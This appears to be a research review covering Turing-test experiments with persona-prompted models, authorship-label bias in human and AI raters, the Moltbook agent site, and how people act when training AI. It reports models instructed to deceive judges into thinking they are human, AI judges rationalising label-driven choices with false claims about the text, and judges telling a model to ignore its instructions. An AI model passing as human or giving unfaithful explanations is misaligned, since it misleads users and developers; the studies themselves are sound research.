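With or without the persona, the prompt told the models that they were in a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the judge they were human. It also gave them the rules of the game, recent news and some facts that participants would know, such as the psychology courses on offer. The persona instruction added that the model should act like a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and inclined to use slang.

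GPT-4.5 had the same underlying abilities with and without the persona, but the instruction to adopt it doubled how often judges took the model for the human. How human a chatbot seems therefore depends heavily on style. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do reliably better than ELIZA in either group, so a researcher who had tested only that version might have concluded that 60 years of progress had made little difference.

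The persona did not have to resemble the people it competed with. GPT-4.5 did at least as well among the online workers as among the students, even though the online workers were nearly twice as old on average and its persona fitted them less well.

Jones and Bergen had tried five instructions on seven models beforehand and kept the best combinations, so a typical persona may be less successful than the ones they used. They argue that needing a persona doesn't undermine a pass, because every program needs some instructions and a developer could train the same style into a model. Bergen adds, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out how to do so.

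### Wrong more often than a coin toss

Judges who met GPT-4.5 with the persona were right only 27% of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of the 254 games. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen it in about 127, and almost certainly in no more than 150. Something in the conversations therefore distinguished GPT-4.5 from people, but the judges mistook it for a sign of being human.

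Under the earlier assumptions about choosing between a pair, 27% correct corresponds to a d′ of about −0.87 for GPT-4.5, compared with about 1.04 for ELIZA. Judges therefore leaned towards the wrong answer with GPT-4.5 nearly as strongly as they leaned towards the right one with ELIZA. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time against GPT-4.5 but only 23% of the time against ELIZA, so she would have needed to know which machine she was facing to benefit from reversing her verdicts.

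Misleading cues could have produced the 73% result by determining only 46% of the verdicts, if they always led judges to choose the machine as the human and the remaining verdicts were coin tosses. Across all the systems, judges were right in 53% of the 1,023 games, so pooling the results would have hidden the problem.

To explain the result, Jones and Bergen suggest that a judge compares each partner with her own idea of how people and AI systems behave. A machine can fit her idea of a person better than a real person does, as the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected did. It can also be judged human because it doesn't fit her idea of an AI. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The ELIZA effect, people's readiness to credit simple programs with human qualities, does not fully explain these choices. The judges probably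 expected an AI to be as polite as a modern assistant, and ELIZA's rules don't produce that politeness.

A machine that judges choose as the human 73% of the time is not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that judges would also choose some people more often than others, because some fit the common idea of a human better. They add, without having tested it, that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

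### What judges asked and what gave the machine away

Judges mostly treated the conversation as social. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked directly whether their partner was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind of test Turing had in mind.

Judges were most often right in games where they said something bizarre, such as typing random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions by telling it to ignore them. They were least often right when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate such experiences because their training text contains many descriptions of what it is like to be in love or feel the wind. Skilful judges may have been more likely to send bizarre messages, so the messages themselves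 may not explain the better verdicts.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were most accurate when they cited how a partner handled questions, such as always asking one back, or what the partner did not know. One judge correctly identified a partner as human because the partner did not know something "any AI should know". That cue would not help against a model told to feign ignorance.

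The students were more accurate than the online workers with all but one of the strategies. Jones and Bergen think this may be because students could test their partners on shared knowledge, such as current slang or places to have lunch on campus. The students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in most games.

### Would more time, expertise or money help?

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so the published paper added an experiment with 15-minute games that judges could not end early. It included 205 new online workers and 396 games, and each of a judge's two conversations had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

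Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Online workers had chosen LLaMa 65% of the time in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped judges, although the drop could be due to chance. Even with the extra time, judges did no better than chance against either language model. Jones and Bergen accept that a conversation lasting an hour or more might be harder for a machine.

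Another objection is that experts might do better than the ordinary people who served as judges. Neither frequent chatbot use nor self-reported knowledge of language models consistently predicted accuracy in any of the three experiments, but this only partly answers the objection because the researchers did not recruit experts. Russell and colleagues' expert readers might have done better, but the clues they used in polished articles might not appear in short, slangy messages.

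The researchers also suggest that judges might judge more accurately if more were at stake, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the main result. Careless judges would have chosen every machine close to half the time, whereas these judges chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4.5 73%. Greater effort would help only if it led judges to use different cues. The bonus offered to readers of dating profiles had made no difference.

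### A newer model in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a test they ran in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Thirty-six people in Finland took part in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Each judge questioned a person and the model, saw both answers side by side, and gave a verdict after every question and another at the end.

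The researchers preregistered the opposite prediction to Jones and Bergen's. They expected judges to beat chance because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. But in the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, true accuracy could be as high as about two-thirds, so the result is weak evidence that Finns cannot recognise the model.

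In 23 verdicts, judges gave colloquial Finnish as a reason, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge pointed to a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, both of which came from the model. Judges did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or tested for known limitations of language models.

Segersven and Henttonen note that language is usually the most reliable cue when one group of people tries to pass as another. In an earlier study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to imitate majority Finns. Experience with human impostors may therefore make judges too confident that a machine will get the language wrong.

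The Finnish test also bears on the objection that models seem human largely because researchers write their personas. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to a model and asked it to write the instruction. It recommended short answers, incomplete sentences, occasional forgetfulness and no lists. The researchers added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a possible cue. Bergen's remark that models don't know how to appear human may therefore already be out of date.

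### Intelligence, imitation or the judge's weakness

Turing argued that if we cannot tell a machine from a person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The main objection has long been that people are poor judges. Jones and Bergen partly accept this objection and conclude that the Turing test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. A more knowledgeable machine may even do worse when judges treat not knowing something as evidence of being human.

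They reject the idea that superficial tricks of style could explain a pass, arguing that a machine must seem more human than half of the people it meets to win half its games. But comparing the machine with a real person doesn't improve the judges' criteria. If judges take slang as the best sign of a person, a machine can meet that standard by using more slang than most people do.

A machine can pass as human because its text contains no sign of its origin, or because the judge misses or misreads the signs. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They gave each of 3,824 people a pair of written answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model, to a question about a short story involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding. The models had not been told to imitate people.

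A simple statistical program that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could tell GPT-4's answers from people's with 98% accuracy, and GPT-5's with 93%. Human performance fell much further. When judges had to pick the human answer, their average sensitivity (d′) was 1.10 against GPT-4 but 0.27 against GPT-5. They still relied on length, although only GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges were using habits suited to older models. Frequent chatbot users seemed to have stopped relying on length when the task was to pick the AI answer.

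In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence from the live conversations. They gave various programs 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and asked which partner in each pair was human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games.

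The persona also made some of the programs less accurate. Human accuracy was 69% without a persona and 40% with one, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 96% to 59%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. It relies on how predictable the wording is to a language model, and the chatty persona apparently did little to change that. However, GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, whereas Claude identified it every time.

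The conversations in the live test therefore did contain differences, which the judges failed to find. The programs had some advantages over the judges. They read finished transcripts instead of having to run two conversations at once, and Hager and colleagues point out that the best programs were newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar output in training. A valid cue is also little help to a human rater if only a statistical program can use it.

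### People taken for machines

In a three-party test, a judge who picks the machine as the human also misjudges the real person. Judges took the real person for the machine in 479 of the 1,023 five-minute games, including 31 in which they chose ELIZA as the human.

When judges assess one conversation at a time, they can mistake people for machines and machines for people at different rates. In a test reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), people misjudged about 30% of spoken dialogues between two humans but only 16% of those between a human and a machine. An online game described in *Who are you?* had the opposite pattern. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% when the partner was a bot, so they must have recognised people more often than bots.

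A more public confusion between human and machine behaviour arose over Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes it as a Reddit-style site where only AI agents may post. It attracted worldwide attention when agents appeared to claim consciousness, start religions and publish manifestos against humanity. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), such posts came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of direct human prompting.

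That conclusion rests largely on timing. An agent running unattended tends to post at regular intervals, while irregular posting suggests that a person keeps stepping in. A security breach on 31 January provided a partial check. It forced the site offline and reset the agents' access, so an unattended agent stayed locked out until its owner noticed. The study found that the reset affected the two kinds of account differently, as expected if the classification was broadly right.

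Timing is still only indirect evidence. A programmer could fake it, as with the iCub robot's button presses, and irregular posting cannot show whether a person wrote a post or only suggested its subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave it more freedom than others. It also found that people had bypassed the site's agent check to post spam. The most active account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the study did not verify that every account was run by a machine.

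Readers who attributed a Moltbook manifesto to a machine may therefore have been only partly right, since a person could have had the idea and a language model written the words. As with the Optimus robots, "machine or person?" has no single correct answer for such a post. The agents that seemed to run by themselves behaved less dramatically. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that they mostly left single comments under other agents' posts, and that those agents almost never reciprocated.

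## The same passages judged under human and AI labels

Judges in a Turing test have to work out who wrote the messages, but in a label experiment, such as Stanley and colleagues' with moving dots, researchers tell raters whether the source is a human or a machine, and this label may be false. By using this method with written passages, researchers can see how much raters' judgments of quality depend on what they believe about the author.

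Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how human and AI labels affect judgments of literary style. The 556 human participants chose an AI passage over a human one 61.5% of the time when the AI passage was labelled as the human author's, and 47.8% when it was labelled as AI-written, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. The difference was 34.3 points when 13 AI models judged the same passages.

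### One bus journey in thirty styles

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story 99 times, each time in a different style, such as a sonnet, Cockney dialect or science fiction. In the story, a man quarrels with another passenger on a bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes.

Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the plain opening version and a short instruction, such as "Rewrite the story as a sonnet". They used whatever it wrote, removing only remarks such as "Here is the rewritten version".

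Participants read a description of a style and chose which of two passages captured it better. Each person made five choices under one of three conditions:

- no labels, and no mention of AI anywhere in the task
- true labels on both passages
- reversed labels, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name and Queneau's passage carried GPT-4's

The label effect is how much more often participants chose GPT-4's passages under reversed labels than under true ones.

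### What the labels changed for readers

Participants who saw no labels chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, a small but reliable preference. With true labels, the figure fell to 47.8%, too close to half to show a preference either way. A developer who had shown raters the true labels would have missed the preference for GPT-4.

A label effect of 13.7 points means swapping the labels would change at least about one in seven verdicts. Nearly all the readers had a university degree, 59% read daily, and the team had excluded people who failed two attention checks. Readers took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 seconds with them, which suggests some used the labels as a shortcut.

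The experiment can't show whether readers penalised the AI label or rewarded the human one, because every labelled pair carried both. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 points and reversed labels raised it by 6.2. If readers without labels assumed that people had written both passages, a penalty for the AI label alone could explain both changes. A mixture of penalty and reward could also explain them. Labelling only one passage in each pair would help separate the two effects.

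### A rule that readers could check

One of the exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when it was correctly labelled as AI, but only 6 of 33 chose it when it was labelled as human.

People did not excuse the broken rule when they believed a person had broken it. They may even have judged the passage more harshly under the human label, but the fall of 20.5 points could be due to chance. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the label effect runs from about −42 points to +1.

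Results for the other styles are just as uncertain. The largest label effect among people was 33 points, for a version that dwells on the sense of touch. But if the true effect were 13.7 points in every style, chance alone would typically spread the 30 measured effects from about −12 to +39, a range that includes 33. The lipogram falls below that range, so it may be a real exception. The label may have mattered less there because readers can check for the forbidden letter, whereas they have no such test for whether a passage sounds noble. However, one exercise is only weak evidence that labels matter less whenever raters can check the work.

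The AI judges responded to the lipogram in the opposite way. They chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labelled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. Haverals and Martin interpret this as leniency towards a supposed human author. But leniency would require noticing that the passage broke the rule, and GPT-4o Mini justified choosing it by claiming that it left out the letter "e". Language models often handle individual letters poorly, so the AI judges may have relied on the label because they could not check the rule.

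### Larger effects in AI judges

Developers often use language models to score the output of other models. A label effect could therefore distort an evaluation with no human raters.

Haverals and Martin gave each of the 13 models the same comparisons three times, then repeated the experiment with other labels. In a second study, 14 models judged passages from all 14. The table shows how often judges chose the AI passage.

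| Judges and labels | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Label effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Queneau and GPT-4 named | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 AI models, Queneau and GPT-4 named | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| AI models, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| AI models, "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
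| Second study, 14 AI models as writers and judges | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

Each of the 13 models had a larger label effect than people did. In the second study, the same model judged the same two passages under true and reversed labels, and its verdict changed in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Since the overall label effect was 25.8 points, about nine in ten of these changes must have favoured the passage with the human label.

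The models' explanations changed along with their verdicts. Queneau's science fiction version contains invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 cited them as a strength when the passage carried the human label and as excessive when it carried the AI label. When one AI-written haiku carried the human label, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred it to Wright's translation for keeping closer to the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The haiku had four lines and didn't follow the pattern, while Wright's translation did.

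To measure how common such reversals were, the team had three other language models classify the arguments in each explanation without seeing the labels. Two people had tested the classification on 98 cases. Arguments about following a formal rule switched to the other passage in 30% of the cases where both explanations used them, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. At least one argument switched in 96% of the cases where the verdict changed and in about 1% of those where it stayed the same.

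A developer therefore can't rely on an AI judge's explanation to show whether a label influenced its choice. The models chose first and explained afterwards, so the explanation may be just a defence of the choice.

### An untested explanation

Haverals and Martin suggest that preference training helped cause the models' deference to human authors. RLHF rewards models for output that people prefer, which may teach them to treat human judgement as the standard. They also suggest that training text often mentions AI writing alongside criticism, and that an AI label therefore makes critical wording more likely.

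The study tests neither idea, because all its judges were finished models rather than versions from before preference training. In those earlier versions, the label effect should be much smaller if preference training is the main cause, but already present if the cause is criticism of AI in the original training text.

Part of the gap between models and people may exist because a person can overlook a label or forget it while reading, whereas a model receives it immediately before the passage. The models used as judges all dated from 2025 or earlier, so label effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

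### A celebrated author's name

In the main experiment, participants saw one passage labelled "Original Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other labelled "AI-generated (GPT-4)". A named author with a translator sounds like someone worth publishing, and "original" suggests that the other passage is an imitation. Queneau also devised the exercises, so readers could sensibly treat his version as the standard for each style. They could have preferred the passage with his label for any of these reasons without being prejudiced against machines.

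About 69% of participants had never heard of the book and only 8% had read it. Haverals and Martin report that the effect remained when they excluded people who knew it. This rules out familiarity with the book as the main cause, but readers who have never heard of Queneau may still be impressed by the label.

The follow-up experiments with plainer labels tested only AI judges. Haverals and Martin rightly emphasise that the same pattern appeared, but the label effect was about a third smaller with the neutral labels and over two-fifths smaller with the "award-winning AI" label. The original wording therefore seems to have increased the effect in models. If it increased the effect by the same proportion in people, their label effect without it would be about 8 or 9 points. That is a guess until someone repeats the experiment on people with neutral labels.

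### Poems, pictures and translations

Other experiments have found that people rate material lower when it is labelled as AI work. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, used poems by well-known poets and by ChatGPT. According to Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that people had written the poems and another that AI had, and gave a third no information about authorship.

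The group told that the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than the group told they were by a human, regardless of who wrote them. The group told nothing about authorship preferred ChatGPT's poems. As with the Queneau passages, an AI label made readers less favourable towards text they otherwise liked slightly or clearly better.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were simpler and easier to understand. In a separate experiment, readers judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than the real poets' poems, apparently because they expected to like human poems more. So liking a poem can lead readers to believe that a person wrote it, and that belief can make them rate it higher.

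Popularity with these readers doesn't show which poems were better. The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

The size of the label effect varies with the material:

- **Pictures.** In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), 119 people rated 28 images with randomly assigned labels. The AI label lowered ratings overall, and most of all for how expensive and how skilful an image seemed.
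- **Translations.** *Human or machine? Do source beliefs shape cognitive bias in post-editing?* (2026) reports average quality scores of 12.35 out of 15 for translations labelled as AI work and 13.67 for those labelled as human work.
- **News headlines.** In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), true AI labels lowered ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. The reduction was similar for true and false headlines, so the label did not help readers tell them apart.
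- **Exam questions.** In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), students rated questions labelled as ChatGPT's less relevant and less well worded. Average ratings stayed between about 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7 under either label, so the difference had little practical importance.

Participants in the translation study also made more changes to translations labelled as AI work (an average of 7.48) than to those labelled as human work (6.35). A label can therefore affect the feedback a developer collects even when people edit the text instead of scoring it.

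Telling raters that a person was involved may not remove the penalty for an AI label. PsyPost describes experiments in which readers judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had written it using AI as a tool. The strongest explanation for their lower ratings was that the story seemed less authentic. The headline study instead attributes the penalty to readers' assumption that AI did all the work, which suggests that a more precise label could help.

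### Sympathy and medical advice

In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues report nine studies in which 6,282 participants received sympathetic replies written by AI but labelled as written by either a person or an AI. Participants found the same replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them.

The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Readers may reasonably care whether the sender meant what they wrote, as they would with a condolence letter, so the effect is hard to call a bias. Rubin and colleagues also found that participants rated replies with a human label lower when they suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped write them. Experimenters therefore can't assume that participants fully believe a human label.

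*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to medical questions from an online forum. It showed people answers from each source under either an AI or a physician label, to separate the effect of the label from that of the true author. ChatGPT's answers had an average empathy rating of 3.25, against 2.60 for the physicians' answers. A physician label raised the ratings of both by a similar amount. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT's answers when people believed a physician had written them.

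If the two effects add up, a comparison with true labels measures the advantage of the AI text minus the penalty for its label, and the two can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) describes a study in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the difference disappeared when both carried true labels. Similarly, a preference for GPT-4 in the Queneau experiment turned into a tie. Developers need the unlabelled comparison to improve the wording, and the labelled one to learn how users will react to an openly labelled chatbot.

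People can rate an AI's empathy higher and still prefer to receive empathy from a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports this preference, and the review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds it in other research too. In some studies, people preferred human empathy even when they had to wait for it.

### When an algorithm's advice carries more weight

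Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite when people made numerical estimates. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some people read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

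The team measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm label and 0.30 for the human one. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would typically move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one. Because the advice was accurate, trusting the algorithm more improved people's guesses.

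The result also held for forecasts of songs' positions in the music charts (0.37 against 0.21) and of how attractive one person would find another (0.38 against 0.26). In a further experiment, 39 of 52 people chose to hear from an algorithm instead of another participant. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the results of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight.

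The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied less on the algorithm than other people, which made them less accurate. Logg and colleagues add that the best-known study of algorithm aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, is often misread. It found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. People who had not seen it make mistakes chose the algorithm more often than a human forecast.

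The contrast with literary style may arise because a weight or a chart position has a correct answer, which people may expect machines to be good at calculating. Logg and colleagues review studies that fit this explanation. People preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, but agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they believed it came from a computer system. The attraction forecasts fit less well because they concern personal taste, although participants were predicting someone else's taste rather than expressing their own.

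The experiments also measured different things. Moving an estimate towards advice shows trust in the advice's accuracy rather than admiration for a piece of work. The advice experiments also compared the algorithm with anonymous participants, a much less impressive human source than the published author GPT-4 was compared with. People might rate GPT-4's passages more generously if they were compared with an anonymous amateur's, and might give an algorithm's estimate less weight if the alternative came from a doctor who weighs patients every day.

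## How people act when they believe a machine is playing or learning

An AI system can learn from what people do as well as from what they say about its output. A bargaining program, for example, might learn which offers to make by recording which ones its users accept. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers of money more often, even when somebody else would benefit from the training.

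### The ultimatum game

All five experiments used the ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum such as $10. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts it, each player gets the agreed share, and if she rejects it, neither gets anything.

People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. A prominent explanation is that unfair offers make responders angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

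If a machine learns from her answer, a responder may reject $2 because she wants it to offer more in future. She doesn't have this reason in a single round with a stranger, where rejecting an offer can't improve later ones.

### Giving up money to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reported two similar experiments a year earlier. In the first, 213 people each played 24 rounds as the responder, receiving offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. An icon showed whether the proposer was an AI or another participant, and each kind appeared in half the rounds.

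The researchers told 110 of these people that their choices would train an AI that they would encounter in a later session. In every round, these people saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The researchers told the other 103 nothing about training.

People in the training group rejected more of the unfair offers, which the team defined as $1 to $3, than the others did. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistic. The training group accepted fair offers about as often as the others.

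Rejecting an offer cost little, because players received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, a player who rejected all the unfair offers gave up about five cents on average. The later session paid 15%, so a player who taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn an extra 45 cents. Players might therefore have rejected unfair offers to earn more later.

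To test this, the second experiment added a group who were told that other participants would face the trained AI but they would not. This group rejected more unfair offers than people who were told nothing about training, by about 0.69 standard deviations. People who expected to face the AI themselves also rejected more than the untold group, by about 0.62 standard deviations, and the two training groups did not differ detectably.

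TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version in which nobody in the study would encounter the trained AI. The results were similar, which counts against the explanation that people trained the AI for others only in the hope that others would do the same for them.

The webcam could also explain the result, because only the training groups saw it and people may act more fairly when something reminds them that they are being watched. Showing a control group the same webcam, with a message that researchers would study their choices, would separate the effect of training from that of observation.

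### After the training ended

The 2024 experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university. Participants could return for a second session, in which the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still showed the change in behaviour.

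Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have changed their view of what a fair offer is. In any of these cases, a developer who treats a later session as a record of people's ordinary behaviour could be recording the effects of the earlier one.

Other research also suggests that how people behave towards machines can carry over to how they treat other people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) describes experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair person. The experiments included no neutral or generous algorithm, so it's unclear whether the unfairness caused the change or whether dealing with any machine would have.

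### A preference or a lesson

A learning system that treats these rejections as ordinary preferences will produce a wrong estimate of what people want. Suppose people normally accept a $3 offer 80% of the time, but only 50% when they are trying to teach a machine. In the Bradley-Terry model, 80% acceptance puts $3 about 1.4 points above getting nothing, while 50% gives the two outcomes equal scores, as if people didn't care which they got. If the system then bargained on their behalf, it would turn down many offers they would have taken.

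The same rejections could help train a proposer. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how much of $10 a program would keep on average if it learned from each kind of behaviour.

| Offer | Accepted in ordinary play | Program keeps | Accepted by people who are teaching | Program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 80% | $5.60 | 50% | $3.50 |
| $4 | 92% | $5.52 | 75% | $4.50 |
| $5 | 99% | $4.95 | 98% | $4.90 |

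A program that maximises its own winnings would learn to offer $3 if trained on ordinary play and $5 if trained on the choices of people who are teaching it. A designer who wants a fair bargaining program might prefer the teaching choices, since they reflect how people want a machine to treat them, but one who wants to predict what people will accept needs the choices from ordinary play.

Teaching of this kind works only if people guess correctly how the machine learns. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants whether the AI would try to make fair offers, maximise its own reward or minimise theirs. An AI trying to minimise participants' reward could respond to rejections by making more of the offers they refuse, since a rejection leaves them with nothing.

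People may also want to teach a machine something harmful. Treiman and colleagues describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

### Were people really teaching?

Participants may not have been thinking about the machine's future behaviour. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that the team had not asked people about their motives, and that participants could simply be "taking the easy way out" by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

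In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this by changing what the AI would learn. In three experiments, participants again responded to offers, but now they trained an AI to act as a responder. They or other participants would make proposals to it in a later session.

Participants who expected to make offers to the AI later had a financial reason to accept every offer they received. They would earn more immediately, and an AI that had learned to accept $1 would later let them keep $9. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they were not calculating how to earn the most. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI.

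This is better evidence against selfish planning than against deliberate teaching, because someone could decide after careful thought that a machine should refuse unfair offers, and accept that this would cost her money later.

People can respond to a machine learning from them only if they notice it, and outside a laboratory they often may not. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to allow training on their data and whether to read information about the training. Most agreed without reading the information, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had much the same effect as a brief one.

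People who choose to read such information may already care more about fairness, so reading may not explain the whole difference. Even so, one website's data could mix ordinary choices from users who skipped the notice with attempts at teaching from users who read it. All these follow-ups come from the same laboratory and use the same game, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other kinds of training.

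### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

Fabian Dvorak and his colleagues studied what people do when a machine takes over another person's decision. The researchers did not tell participants that the machine would learn from their decisions. They first reported the experiment in a preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024). The figures below come from the published version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025).

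In the main experiment, 2,905 participants played the ultimatum game and four other games for money. One player in each pair had support from a January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Depending on the condition, ChatGPT took over that player's decision at random or when the player chose to delegate it. The player received the money either way.

In the open conditions, the other player made two decisions, one for a person and one for ChatGPT. The table compares them.

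| Decision | When a person decides for the other side | When ChatGPT decides for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer the player would accept, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trusting the other side with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal always pays the individual more | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt, where cooperation pays best if both players do it | 76% | 70% |
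| Making the most common choice when both players try to name the same planet | 69% | 60% |

Dvorak and colleagues treat the lower offers as a sign of less concern for equality. In a questionnaire, participants said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, even though a person would still receive the money. But a proposer might also offer less because she expects ChatGPT to accept less, and it did accept lower offers than people did. The difference of 0.28 points could therefore reflect strategy as well as less concern for equality.

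The preprint estimated that involving AI reduced expected payoffs in the ultimatum game by about 10%. The researchers calculated this by matching people's decisions towards ChatGPT with other people's decisions towards ChatGPT, leaving out ChatGPT's own decisions. The published version includes those decisions and finds that average payoffs rose, because ChatGPT made higher offers and accepted lower ones. The 10% loss is a better estimate of what would happen if two people each mistook the other for a machine.

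### Three beliefs about the machine

A responder may believe that her partner is a machine, that a machine made the offer, or that a machine will learn from her answer. These beliefs can occur separately. For example, assistant software may choose an offer for a person who keeps the money, and the software may or may not learn from the reply. The table shows which beliefs the experiments varied.

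| Experiment | My partner is a machine | A machine made this offer or decision | A machine will learn from me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues, 2023 | Varied | Varied together with the partner | Varied separately |
| Dvorak and colleagues | No, a person always received the money | Varied | Not varied |
| *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012) | No, the proposer was always a person | Varied | Not varied |

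In the 2012 experiment, 50 responders saw both the offer and its alternative. Sometimes the human proposer had chosen between the two, and sometimes a computer had chosen for the proposer. Keeping eight units out of ten looks greedy if the proposer chose it over an even split, but not if a computer did. The paper reports that the proposer's intention affected how responders took the alternatives into account.

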